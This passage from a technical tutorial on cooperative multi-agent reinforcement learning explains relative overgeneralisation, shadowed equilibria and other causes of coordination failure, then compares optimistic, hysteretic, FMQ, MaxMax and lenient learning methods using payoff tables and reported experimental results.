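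In Wei and Luke's game, described earlier, averaging leads both agents to overlook the 10 at (a, a) and settle for the 7 at (c, c). The lowest reward in every row and column of the table is 0, so none of the nine joint actions shadows (a, a). Relative overgeneralisation therefore occurs here without a shadowed equilibrium. Fulda and Ventura's definition does cover this case, because an agent that prefers c can get at most 7 and so misses the 10.

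The opposite case already occurs in the penalty game when k is between −8 and 0. There, (b, b) shadows the two optimal equilibria, although a and c still have higher average payoffs than b against a random partner. Having two tied optima can cause separate problems, so the following game has only one.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 100 | −1 | 0 |
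| **Agent 1 plays b** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A deviation from (a, a), the best equilibrium, can earn −1, while the worst deviation from (c, c) earns 0, so (c, c) shadows (a, a). But against a random partner, a averages 33, c averages 0.33 and b averages −0.33, so an averaging learner should favour a.

Action a remains the best response to almost any behaviour by the partner. If the partner plays a, b and c with probabilities p, q and r, then a is worth 100p − q, b is worth −p and c is worth r. Action a is therefore better than c if 100p > q + r. Since q + r = 1 − p, this means that p must exceed 1/101, or about 1 per cent, and a is then better than b too. Even if both agents had settled on (c, c), exploration with ε = 0.1 would make each of them play a about 3 per cent of the time, which is enough to make a the better choice for the other. In the climbing game,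 the same exploration keeps agents away from a.

| Game | Worst deviation from (a, a) | Worst deviation from (c, c) | Does (c, c) shadow (a, a)? | Best-looking action against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | −30 | 0 | Yes | c |
| Wei and Luke's game | 0 | 0 | No | c |
| The game with 100 | −1 | 0 | Yes | a |

The definitions disagree because whether an equilibrium is shadowed depends only on the worst deviations, not on the reward for coordinating. In the last game, (c, c) would still shadow (a, a) if the 100 were 3 or 3,000. It also does not matter whether the worst deviations differ by 1 point or 30.

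To predict which action an averaging learner will move towards, one should therefore calculate what each action earns against the partner's likely behaviour. Relative overgeneralisation and action shadowing both rest on this comparison, but it gives only the direction of learning at a particular moment. In the penalty game with k = −100, averages against a random partner strongly favour b, yet Matignon and colleagues' plain Q-learners usually escaped b under the best exploration schedule. When the researchers kept the initial temperature at 5,000 and changed only how fast it fell, the share of runs that reached an optimal equilibrium ranged from 0 to 96.6 per cent. In the climbing game, their best schedule succeeded in just 16 per cent of runs.

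A shadowed equilibrium is risky for agents that have already coordinated on it, because one of them may then explore or make a mistake. Suppose both agents in the climbing game explore with ε = 0.1. Around (a, a), their average reward falls from 11 to about 7.7, mostly because of the −30 penalties, while around (c, c) it falls only from 5 to about 4.5. At this exploration rate, (a, a) still gives the higher average reward, but each agent's trial actions there reduce both agents' rewards much more than they do around (c, c).

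## Other causes of coordination failure and how to tell them apart

Relative overgeneralisation is one of several reasons why a team may earn less than it could. For common-payoff games, Matignon and colleagues list five causes of coordination failure: miscoordination, where agents choose parts of different good solutions; random rewards, which agents may misread; exploration by other agents, which can disturb learning; shadowed equilibria; and the non-stationarity that affects all independent learners. They warn that the list may not be complete. If the agents do not share a common payoff, their interests may also conflict.

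### Miscoordination

Wei and Luke illustrate miscoordination with a game that has two equally good equilibria.

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 10 |

As in Sheng and colleagues' example, two agents can value both actions correctly and still choose different ones, because they have no reason to prefer either. If each picks at random, they earn 5 on average. Fulda and Ventura point out that a convention fixed in advance, such as driving on the right, is enough to prevent such mismatches.

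Learning often breaks the tie without a convention. If agent 2 plays a with probability p, agent 1's action a is worth 10p and its action b is worth 10(1 − p). Once p exceeds 1/2, agent 1 does better with a, which strengthens agent 2's preference for a. Averaging over the partner's actions helps the agents here, whereas in the climbing game it leads them away from the best joint action. In the penalty game with k = 0, all five learning rules that Matignon and colleagues tested reached an optimum in every run. A mismatch can persist if both agents react at the same moment. At (a, b) both earn nothing, so both switch and arrive at (b, a).

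Matignon and colleagues call this problem the Pareto-selection problem, after "Pareto-optimal", which describes an outcome that cannot be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Fulda and Ventura call it the equilibrium selection problem. In game theory, however, "equilibrium selection" also covers the choice between a good equilibrium and a worse one, so relative overgeneralisation would count as a failure of equilibrium selection too. The meaning of "miscoordination" also varies. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* uses it as a synonym for Pareto-selection, but Palmer and colleagues use it for costly mismatches in general, including those that cause relative overgeneralisation.

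Having several optima causes trouble only if combining actions from different optima lowers the reward. If k in the penalty game were 10, every combination of a and c would give a reward of 10, and the agents could choose freely between these actions. Matignon and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the equilibria to be incompatible, meaning that the reward falls if one agent takes its action from the other equilibrium. Fulda and Ventura's formula has no such requirement and includes any game with more than one best joint action, although they mention only cases in which the agents must coordinate their choice when they explain it.

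### Random rewards

The climbing game becomes harder if (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of always giving 7. Matignon and colleagues take this variant from Kapetanakis and Kudenko. The average reward for (b, b) is still 7, so (a, a), which always gives 11, is still the best joint action.

An agent that scores actions by their average reward faces the same long-run averages as before. It still tends to end at (b, b), because it underrates a when its partner often plays something else. An agent that scores actions by their highest reward would choose a in the original game. In the random version, it has seen b bring 14 through a lucky draw and a bring only 11, so it overrates b and chooses it. Both agents can therefore end at (b, b), with an average reward of 7.

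An independent learner cannot easily tell whether its rewards vary by chance or because its partner is changing actions. Suppose that agent 1 plays b four times and receives 14, 0, 0 and 14. Agent 2 may have played b every time, with chance deciding the reward. Or each pair of actions may have a fixed reward, and agent 2 may have switched between an action that yields 14 with b and one that yields 0. In that case b could be worth keeping, because agent 2 may settle on the better action, and agent 1 would then receive 14 every time. If chance decided the rewards, b will never average more than 7. Agent 1's record is identical in both cases, since it contains only its own actions and rewards. A joint-action learner also observes agent 2's actions, so it would see whether agent 2 played b all four times.

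In a fully random version of the game, every cell has two possible rewards. For example, the joint action (a, a) gives a reward of 10 or 12, and (b, c) gives 12 or 0. The averages are the same as before, except that (c, b) now averages 6 instead of 0. The highest reward for a is now 12, but c can also give 12, and b can still give 14.

Apparent randomness can also come from poor sensors. In one of Matignon and colleagues' tests, four agents tried to surround a prey on a grid, but each perceived another agent's position only as one of 16 coarse readings. The same observation could then be followed by different results, even if every agent acted consistently.

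### Exploration by other agents

When one agent tries an action, the rewards of all the others change as well. Matignon and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the alter-exploration problem. Suppose that each of n agents explores with probability ε, independently of the others. One agent refrains from exploring with probability 1 − ε, and all n refrain at once with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability that at least one agent explores is therefore

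1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.1, this is 19 per cent for two agents, 65 per cent for 10, and over 99.99 per cent for 100. In the largest group, the agents almost never see the result of everyone playing their preferred actions. (The figures for actual departures are slightly lower, because an ε-greedy agent that picks at random sometimes picks its favourite. With three actions each, at least one of 10 agents departs from its favourite about half the time.)

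Reducing each agent's exploration helps, but the agents then learn more slowly about their alternatives. Each of 100 agents would have to explore only about once in 950 rounds to keep the probability that at least one explores in a given round at 10 per cent, and learning would be very slow at that rate. Matignon and colleagues set ε to 0.0005 in a simulation of 270 small actuators that push an object across a surface, and at least one agent still explored in about 13 per cent of rounds.

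A single exploratory action can undo a good joint policy. Suppose both agents in the climbing game have settled on (a, a). Each estimates 11 for a, 5 for c (left over from earlier play) and a negative value for b, and each has a learning rate of 0.3. Agent 2 now tries b once. The reward is −30, so agent 1 lowers its estimate of a from 11 to −1.3 and switches to c. Agent 2 returns to a in the next round, but a now earns 0, and agent 2's estimate of a falls to 7.7, 5.4 and 3.8 over three rounds. Agent 2 then switches to c as well, and the pair earns 5 instead of 11. With a learning rate of 0.1, agent 1's estimate of a would have fallen only to 6.9, and it would have kept playing a.

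Matignon and colleagues describe this as a vicious circle in which agents treat a brief trial as a change of policy, adapt to it too quickly, and so create further instability. In the example, agent 2's reward for action a comes to depend on a trial it made several rounds earlier. *The world of Independent learners is not Markovian* sets out formal conditions under which other learners make an environment non-Markovian, meaning that the current state and the agent's own action no longer determine the probabilities of what follows.

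Palmer and colleagues distinguish two levels of exploration in tasks with many steps. A single random move may cause a collision or a detour, which adds noise to the estimates. Exploration can also change an agent's entire course of action and therefore the outcome of the episode, much as switching from a to b does in the climbing game.

Agents may even come to rely on one another's random actions. In *CLEANing the Reward*, HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014) call the disturbance from these actions "exploratory action noise" and study it in a task where the agents' actions are summed and the shared reward is highest at a particular total. For instance, if the best total is 100 and random actions add 20 on average, the agents' learned choices will tend to supply only about 80, so the total falls short once exploration stops. In their experiment, performance did fall when the agents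 stopped exploring after 1,000 episodes.

In HolmesParker and colleagues' remedy, each agent plays its preferred action and explores alternatives only by calculating how the shared reward would have changed if it had played them. With 1,000 agents, this method came close to the best possible performance and did five times as well as the next best method. But the experiment used a single artificial task, and the method requires agents to calculate rewards for joint actions that never took place, which independent learners normally cannot do.

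Alter-exploration and relative overgeneralisation often occur together, because much of the variation in teammates' actions that agents average over comes from exploration. But relative overgeneralisation draws agents towards a worse equilibrium, whereas alter-exploration can also drive them away from the best one after they have found it.

### Conflicting interests

In a prisoner's dilemma the agents receive different rewards. Each cell below lists agent 1's reward first.

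| Prisoner's dilemma | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns an agent 2 points more than cooperating if its partner cooperates, and 1 point more if its partner defects. An agent that learns its own payoffs perfectly will therefore defect, even if it knows that its partner is about to cooperate. The resulting outcome, (1, 1), looks like another coordination failure because both agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the climbing game, however, an agent that knew its partner would choose action *a* would also choose *a*.

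To change the result, a designer has to change the incentives. If both agents received the sum of the two rewards, for example, mutual cooperation would pay 6, one-sided defection 5 and mutual defection 2. Cooperation would then be the better choice whatever the partner did. (If the game is repeated and agents remember past moves, threats of retaliation can also sustain cooperation, but the learners described so far keep no such memory.)

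Some papers blur this distinction. *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates relative overgeneralisation with what it calls a "social dilemma game", in which the payoff is very bad if only one agent chooses action A. Some writers use "social dilemma" broadly enough to include games such as the stag hunt, discussed later. Diagnosis depends mainly on whether an agent would still avoid A if it knew that its partner would choose A.

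Agents that appear to be on the same team may also have conflicting incentives. In Simple Spread, a common test task, all agents share a penalty that depends on how far the nearest agent is from each landmark, but each also receives its own penalty for collisions. An agent could therefore increase its own reward by avoiding a collision, even when doing so reduces the team's reward.

### Separating the causes

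A low total reward is not enough to identify the cause of a failure. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one that arises from incompatible choices rather than from an agent's inability to act well alone. But they acknowledge that their experiments measure only low reward, which is not enough to distinguish the two.

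One method looks for warning signs in the agents' Q-values. Agents that share a reward should expect roughly the same total from the same starting state, so a wide gap between their highest Q-values suggests trouble. One test paired an agent that could speak but not move with an agent that had to find the right landmark. The method, combined with a search for difficult starting positions, found 1,008 low-reward episodes in 4,444 runs, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. In one version of Simple Spread, though, it selected starting positions that led to higher rewards than random ones did. The method would also miss relative overgeneralisation in the climbing game, because both agents expect 7 once they have settled on (b, b), which leaves no gap to detect.

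In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) record agents' actions as well as their rewards, and find that teams with nearly identical total rewards can coordinate very differently. In their main test, agents choose among tasks at different locations. If several choose the same task, the nearest agent keeps it and the others lose a turn. Frequent clashes are direct evidence of mismatched choices. A team that has settled on a poor equilibrium might have very few clashes, because its agents agree on an inferior plan. But Cardei and colleagues caution that few clashes can also mean that the agents are doing little.

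A more direct approach is to change one condition at a time and see whether the good outcome returns. The procedure below does not come from any of these papers and is untested. It requires a simulator, a known joint policy that is better than the learned one, and many runs, because a single run may succeed by luck.

| Change | Result to look for | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the partners at the best joint policy and let one agent relearn from scratch | The agent learns its part | The partners' behaviour contributed to the failure |
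| Start all agents at the best joint policy, with and without exploration | They leave it only when they explore | Alter-exploration |
| Replace each random reward with its average | The agents now find the best joint policy | Reward noise |
| Break ties between equally rated actions by a fixed rule | The agents' choices now match | Miscoordination |

Holding the partners' actions fixed mainly tests incentives and basic competence. If an agent still does not learn its part, its incentives are the problem when the action it chooses earns it more than that part would. For example, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma will defect even against a fixed cooperator. Otherwise, the agent is learning badly. Success is less informative, because miscoordination, alter-exploration and relative overgeneralisation can all disappear once the partners stop varying their actions. The agent must relearn from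 scratch, because old estimates can mislead it. If it values each action by the highest reward received and once received 14 for b, it will keep playing b against a partner fixed at a, because repeated penalties of −30 do not lower that maximum.

The exploration test starts agents at the best joint policy because they may not find it without exploring. If they stay there even while exploring, the problem is probably reaching that policy. Switching exploration off after ordinary training gives a less clear result. If the reward rises, random actions were probably lowering it. If it falls, as it did for HolmesParker and colleagues, the agents may have adapted to one another's random actions, so a fall does not mean that exploration was harmless.

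Removing reward noise can fail to help even when noise matters. In the climbing game where (b, b) pays 14 or 0, averaging agents tend to end at (b, b). Replacing the random reward with a fixed 7 leaves them there because of relative overgeneralisation. If they keep the random reward but score actions by their maximum, they also end at (b, b), because it sometimes pays 14. Only making both changes leads them to (a, a). Palmer and colleagues note that a remedy for one problem often leaves agents vulnerable to another, so if single changes fail, it is also worth testing pairs.

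A tie-breaking rule should apply only after learning, and only to actions that an agent rates equally. If the designer of a penalty game with k = −100 instead forbids c from the start, this removes the penalty as well as one of the two optimal equilibria. Against a random partner, the average reward for playing a rises from −30 to 5, while b averages only 1. The agents would now find (a, a), but the result would not show whether the original problem was miscoordination or relative overgeneralisation.

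To test for relative overgeneralisation, one can record how often the partners choose each action early in training and calculate the average return of each of the agent's actions against that mixture. Relative overgeneralisation is the likely cause if this average favours the agent's part in a worse equilibrium, but the agent learns its part in the best joint policy when its partners are fixed to theirs. The record should not come from later in training because once the partners have settled on the worse equilibrium, the agent's part in it will usually have the higher average, whatever led them there.

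## Optimistic and hysteretic learning

*An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Lauer and Riedmiller, 2000) aims to prevent relative overgeneralisation by removing the averaging that causes it. In its algorithm, distributed Q-learning, each agent is an optimistic learner. The agent values an action by the best reward it has brought and ignores worse ones, assuming that a teammate's error or exploration caused them.

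### Distributed Q-learning step by step

In a game with one state, each agent stores a value for each of its actions and, separately, one preferred action, which it plays unless it is exploring. After playing action a and receiving reward r, it takes two steps:

1. It raises the stored value of a to r if r is higher, and otherwise leaves the value alone.
2. It makes a its preferred action only if step 1 has raised the highest value in its whole table.

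The stored values must start no higher than the lowest possible reward, because a value that starts too high can never come down.

In the climbing game, two optimistic learners may first settle on (b, b), as Claus and Boutilier's learners did. But when one tries a while the other plays b, the penalty of −30 does not change its table. Once both try a in the same round, they receive 11 and prefer a from then on. If each explores with ε = 0.1, this happens in about one round in 900.

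The second step settles ties between equally good equilibria. Because the agents share every reward, the highest reward so far rises for all of them in the same round. Each agent then stores the action it played in that round, so their preferred actions always come from the same joint action. In the penalty game, agents that find (a, a) first will keep it when they later try (c, c), because another reward of 10 does not raise the maximum. Without this step, each agent would value a and c equally and choose between them at random. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, tested optimistic learners without the tie rule on the penalty game with k = −100, and 50.6 per cent of 3,000 runs ended at an optimum.

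In a game with many states, the agent compares its stored value with r + γ maxᵤ Q(s′, u) instead of r alone. The algorithm then finds an optimal joint policy if the game is deterministic, meaning that a joint action in a given state always has the same result, and if the agents keep trying every joint action in every state. The proof compares the agents with an imaginary central learner that stores a value for each joint action:

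1. If all values start low enough, the central learner's values only ever rise, and they converge to the true optimal values.
2. Each agent's value for its own action always equals the highest central value among the joint actions that include it. This holds at the start, and every update preserves it, because the agents and the central learner use the same reward and the same best value for the next state.
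3. The agents' highest value in each state therefore converges to the optimum, and the tie rule makes them store matching parts of a joint action that achieves it.

*(A Partial Survey of) Decentralized, Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes this as learning the same Q-function as centralised Q-learning. Strictly, each agent learns only the maximum of that function over its teammates' actions, which is all it needs.

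The proof fails if rewards are random. In the partly random climbing game, where (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0, a single 14 permanently raises the value of b above a's 11. When Matignon and colleagues tested the algorithm on this game in 2012, 7 per cent of runs ended at (a, a). The agents in those runs must never have received the 14, because stored values never fall, so longer training would leave fewer such runs. Random transitions between states cause the same problem, because an agent will value an action as if its luckiest outcome were certain.

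### Two learning rates

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, is a compromise between the maximum and the average. A hysteretic learner raises its estimates at a rate α and lowers them at a smaller rate β:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)] if r ≥ Q(a)

Q(a) ← Q(a) + β [r − Q(a)] if r < Q(a).

If β equals α, hysteretic Q-learning is the same as plain Q-learning. If β is zero, estimates never fall, as in distributed Q-learning. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, a penalty of −30 lowers an estimate of 11 to 10.59, whereas plain Q-learning would lower it to 6.9.

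How much smaller β must be depends on the game. (The calculations in the rest of this subsection do not come from the papers.) Write ρ for β/α, and suppose that agent 1's partner in the climbing game chooses uniformly at random. Action a then brings 11, −30 and 0 equally often. An estimate q between 0 and 11 stops drifting when the upward and downward corrections balance:

α(11 − q) = β[(q + 30) + q], so q = (11 − 30ρ)/(1 + 2ρ).

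Agent 1's action c brings 5 a third of the time and otherwise 0, so its resting value satisfies

α(5 − q) = 2βq, so q = 5/(1 + 2ρ).

Action a therefore beats c only if 11 − 30ρ > 5, so the lowering rate must be below one fifth of the raising rate. Agent 2 needs a still lower rate because its action c gives rewards of 0, 6 and 5. The value of that action settles at (6 + 5ρ)/(1 + 2ρ) when ρ is at most one fifth, so a beats it only if ρ is below one seventh. Action b ranks below a for both agents throughout this range.

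| β/α | Agent 1's values for a, b, c | Agent 2's values for a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain Q-learning) | −6.33, −5.67, 1.67 | −6.33, −7.67, 3.67 |
| 0.2 | 3.57, 3.18, 3.57 | 3.57, 0.71, 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.67, 4.76, 4.17 | 6.67, 3.33, 5.42 |
| 0 (maximum only) | 11, 7, 5 | 11, 7, 6 |

These values assume that the partner keeps choosing at random. If agent 2 has already settled on c and explores with ε = 0.1, then at ρ = 0.1 agent 1's values for a, b and c converge to about 2.1, 5.9 and 5.0, so agent 1 would move to b, as a plain learner would. Hysteresis therefore works best if the agents learn the value of a while both still explore widely, which helps to explain why Matignon and colleagues recommend choosing the exploration schedule carefully.

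Random rewards impose two requirements on ρ that no fixed value can meet. If both agents settle on (b, b) in the partly random climbing game, each agent's estimate of b's value levels off at 14/(1 + ρ), or 12.7 when ρ = 0.1. To value b below the 11 available from a, an agent needs ρ above 3/11, or about 0.27. But agent 2 prefers a during random play only if ρ is below about 0.14, and noise in the rewards for b does not relax that limit. A hysteretic pair can still succeed if it reaches (a, a) before it settles on (b, b), but this depends on timing and luck.

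In the 2007 experiments, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, hysteretic learners reached the optimum in 99.5 per cent of runs of the ordinary climbing game and 99.8 per cent of runs of the penalty game. Plain learners reached it in 12.1 and 64 per cent of runs, respectively. Matignon and colleagues also tested two simulated robots that tilt a table to keep a ball at its centre, and two predators that must catch a prey together. In both tasks, the hysteretic learners matched a central learner that chose both agents' actions. In the pursuit task, each agent stored 48,510 values, compared with 242,550 for the central learner.

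### Counting how often the best reward recurs

An optimistic learner would be less easily misled by a lucky 14 if it also recorded how often the 14 came back. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a rule on this record, the frequency maximum Q-value heuristic (FMQ). The agent scores each action by

E(a) = Q(a) + c · F(a) · Rmax(a),

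where Q(a) is the ordinary running average, Rmax(a) the highest reward that a has brought, F(a) the share of plays of a that brought it, and c a weight that the designer chooses. The agent then applies Boltzmann exploration to these scores instead of to the Q-values.

With the weight c set to 10, a pair that has coordinated on (a, a) scores a at 11 + 10 × 1 × 11, or 121. A pair at the partly random (b, b) scores b at 7 + 10 × 0.5 × 14, or 77, because the 14 appears only half the time. The rule also corrects the ranking during random play, when agent 2's action a scores −6.33 + 10 × ⅓ × 11, or 30.3, compared with 23.7 for action c. For agent 2's action a to outscore action c in the ordinary climbing game, the weight must exceed 6.

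Kapetanakis and Kudenko reported that their agents almost always converged to the optimal joint action, even with high penalties for failed coordination. This success depended on the exploration schedule. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat found in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games* that the original rule succeeded in only 23 per cent of runs of the ordinary climbing game when the agents explored at a constant rate of 0.1. The rule fails because F(a) counts every play of action a, including those before the agent first received the maximum reward. If an agent has played a 50 times before it first receives 11, the new maximum has occurred once in 51 plays, so F(a) is about 0.02 and the bonus almost disappears. The agent then rarely chooses a again, so F(a) has little chance to recover.

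Matignon and colleagues' recursive version resets F(a) to 1 whenever an action brings a new maximum. After that, F(a) moves a small step towards 1 each time the maximum recurs and a small step towards 0 each time it does not. Their version also removes the weight c:

E(a) = [1 − F(a)] · Q(a) + F(a) · Rmax(a).

The score now lies between the average and the maximum. The agent stays optimistic when the best reward nearly always recurs, but the score moves towards the average when the reward varies. The agent also keeps its current action until another one scores higher, as in distributed Q-learning. F is about 0.5 at the partly random (b, b), so b scores 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5, only just below the 11 for a. If the lucky reward were somewhat larger, b would score higher than a and the rule would fail.

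With this version, agents that explored at a constant rate found the optimum in every run of both the ordinary and the partly random climbing game. The version's main limitation is that it works only in games with one state.

### The 2012 comparison

Matignon and colleagues compared these three methods with plain Q-learning and with WoLF PHC ("win or learn fast" policy hill climbing). A WoLF PHC agent stores the probability of each action separately from its Q-values. It changes these probabilities slowly when its current policy does better than its past average, and quickly when it does worse.

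Each figure below is the percentage of 500 runs that ended with the agents' preferred actions forming an optimal joint action. A dash marks an untested combination.

| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Partly random climbing game | Fully random climbing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 97 | 16 | – | – |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 7 | – |
| WoLF PHC | 0 | 0 | – | – |
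| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

The methods were tested under different conditions. Matignon and colleagues tuned exploration separately for each method, partly by trial and error. In the climbing game, the plain learners had a learning rate of 0.9 and 1,000 rounds, while the others had lower rates and 3,000 or 5,000 rounds. They acknowledge that a smaller learning rate might have improved plain Q-learning, though it would have learned much more slowly. The 82 per cent for hysteretic learners is also sensitive to such choices, since the same researchers had earlier obtained 60 per cent in the same game.

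The exploration schedule alone could determine whether plain Q-learners succeeded in the penalty game with k = −100. The temperature started at 5,000 and was multiplied by a fixed factor after each round. Each factor was tested in 1,000 trials of 3,000 rounds.

| Cooling factor | Runs that reached an optimum | Temperature at the end (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 61.7% | practically 0 |
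| 0.995 | 84% | 0.001 |
| 0.997 | 96.6% | 0.6 |
| 0.998 | 73.4% | 12 |

With a decay factor of 0.9, the temperature drops below 1 after about 80 rounds, before the agents have learned much. With 0.998, it is still 12 at the end, so agents choosing between rewards of 10 and 2 keep exploring heavily. The starting temperature mattered far less. At a factor of 0.995, lowering it from 5,000 to 500 or 100 changed the success rate by little more than a percentage point. A designer who does not know the payoffs would struggle to choose a schedule this precisely. Distributed Q-learning and recursive FMQ worked with a constant exploration rate.

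### More agents and more states

Matignon and colleagues designed a penalty game for two to five agents to test larger groups. The group receives 10 if at least half play a and the rest play c, but −100 if fewer than half play a and the rest play c. It receives 2 if at least half play b and the rest play c, and most other combinations give a reward of 0. In the random version, the 2 becomes 12 or 6 with equal probability, an average of 9. Each table cell lists the success rate with fixed rewards, then with random rewards.

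| Agents | Plain | Distributed | WoLF PHC | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 86 | 99 / 99 | 100 / 99 |
| 3 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 87 | 99 / 98 | 100 / 99 |
| 4 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 14 | 91 / 92 |
| 5 | 100 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 1 | 91 / 56 | 97 / 94 |

In the two-agent game, averaging favours the right action, because a averages 6.67 against a random partner and b only 1.33. With three agents, a averages −7.8 against random partners and b averages 0.67, but plain learners still succeeded when they had 30,000 rounds and a slow schedule. With four or five agents and random rewards, every method except recursive FMQ did much worse. Distributed Q-learning failed at every group size, because a single reward of 12 is enough to make b look better than a. Matignon and colleagues suggest that hysteretic learners struggled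 partly because each agent needs to be more optimistic the more the others explore, so β has to suit the amount of exploration.

Boutilier's small 1999 game tests whether the methods can coordinate over several steps. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe path with a reward of 7 and a path to a state where the agents must make matching choices. If they match, they receive the best reward; otherwise they receive k. Agent 1 must therefore judge the first step by how well the pair will coordinate at the second. In the random version, the safe path gives 14 or 0 instead of 7. All the methods explored at the same constant rate, and each percentage below comes from 200 runs.

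| Method | Fixed, k = 0 | Fixed, k = −100 | Random, k = 0 | Random, k = −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 100 | 6 | 100 | 12 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| WoLF PHC | 100 | 8 | 100 | 14 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39 |

Every failed run ended on the safe path. Penalties alone are enough to make plain learners fail, as is noise alone for optimistic learners. Hysteretic learners can handle either one, but usually fail when both are present.

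The algorithms ranked less consistently on larger tasks. Two predators on a 10 × 10 grid earned 10 for catching a prey together and lost 50 for colliding or attacking alone. Hysteretic and WoLF PHC learners made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps, optimistic learners about 25, and plain learners the fewest. But the optimistic learners incurred 6,109 penalties in the last 1,000 trials, compared with 2,325 for the plain learners, because their tables do not record penalties. With four predators and coarse sensors, optimistic learners failed to coordinate, and WoLF PHC had the best average, although two of its five runs produced no captures.

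In the simulation of 270 actuators pushing an object, plain Q-learning took about 20 steps to reach a goal that could be reached in three under ideal conditions. Hysteretic learners performed similarly but hit the penalised edges more often, and optimistic learners failed. At most 16 actuators affect the object at any moment, so the size of the group was less of an obstacle than it seems.

Matignon and colleagues recommend distributed Q-learning for deterministic games but found no method that solved every combination of problems. They count even recursive FMQ's 58 per cent result in the fully random climbing game as a failure. In 2004, Lauer and Riedmiller published another method, which has a convergence proof and uses numbered lists of values to let agents distinguish joint actions without observing them. These lists grow with the number of joint actions, which makes the method impractical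 for most games with many states.

### Optimism with neural networks

Tables become too large for tasks with continuous positions and movements, so agents estimate values with neural networks. Keeping only the maximum is risky with a network, because a rule that never lowers a value would preserve every overestimate the network makes. Hysteretic learning is easier to use with networks because the agent can still correct overestimates, though more slowly.

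Zhu and colleagues proposed a different form of optimism in MaxMax Q-learning (2024). What an agent's action leads to depends partly on its teammates, so each agent learns the range of next states that could follow its own action. It samples possible next states from this range, adds the one that actually occurred, and updates its Q-value towards

max over s′ of [R(s, s′) + γ maxᵤ Q(s′, u)],

where R is a learned estimate of the reward. The maximum over next states stands in for the best behaviour of the teammates. A one-state game such as the climbing game has no differing next states from which to infer this behaviour, so the method does not apply there directly.

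The theory assumes a deterministic environment and sufficiently smooth rewards and values. If the best sampled state always lies within a distance ε of the best possible one, the error in the Q-values is at most Kε/(1 − γ), where K is a constant that depends on the task. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 100Kε, so small sampling errors can matter. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the number of samples needed may grow exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

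One experiment compared MaxMax Q-learning with a hysteretic version of DDPG, a deep learning method for continuous actions, and with several other independent learners. In one task, two agents had to enter a target area together and were penalised if one entered alone. When the penalty rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the average return of MaxMax Q-learning fell from −15.7 to −18.0, while that of hysteretic DDPG fell from −19.1 to −50.1. Ordinary independent DDPG fell from −30.9 to −60.3.

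MaxMax Q-learning had the highest average return in all eight two-agent tests, but with eight runs per method, its 95 per cent confidence interval overlapped with that of hysteretic DDPG in five of them. Zhu and colleagues report that it also stayed ahead in a version of one task with random transitions and rewards, which the theory does not cover. They designed the main tests to produce relative overgeneralisation, and when they used the tasks' default rewards, where this problem was not significant, MaxMax Q-learning only matched the other methods.

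## Lenient learning

A hysteretic learner discounts low rewards by the same factor throughout learning. Discounting them makes sense early on, because the other agents are still choosing actions more or less at random. Once those agents have settled, a low reward is more likely to mean that the action is poor. A lenient learner therefore ignores low rewards early in learning and gives them more weight as it gains experience. Panait, Sullivan and Luke first presented the argument for lenience in a two-page conference paper in 2006, and gave the full version in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning* (2013).

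### Why forgiveness should come early

The argument uses a landscape like Wiegand's, with a broad peak worth 950 and a narrow one worth 1,050. Suppose an agent tries to rank its own actions while its partner chooses at random. It gets the ranking wrong if it averages 5 or even 20 rewards for each action, but comes close to the correct ranking if it keeps only the best of 20.

Collecting many rewards and keeping only the best is most useful at the start, before the partner settles. Once the partner's choices cluster tightly around the broad peak, even the best of 20 rewards no longer shows that a better peak exists, because both agents would have to change their choices to reach it. If the partner's choices cluster around the narrow peak instead, five rewards show it about as well as 20.

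Panait, Sullivan and Luke first tested this on cooperative coevolution, with 1,024 actions per agent. Their algorithm scored each action by the best reward it earned with several partners. The lenient version paired each action with ten partners in the first five generations and two in every later one. All versions had the same budget of 17,600 evaluations. Over 250 runs, the lenient version averaged 1,047.1, compared with 1,042.3 for the best fixed number of partners (nine). Using a single partner averaged 960.3, barely above the lower peak. The lenient version also did better on three other test functions, though by tiny margins and with one tie, and did no differently on a fourth. Panait and colleagues chose the schedule ad hoc and tried no others.

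### Scoring an action by the best of N rewards

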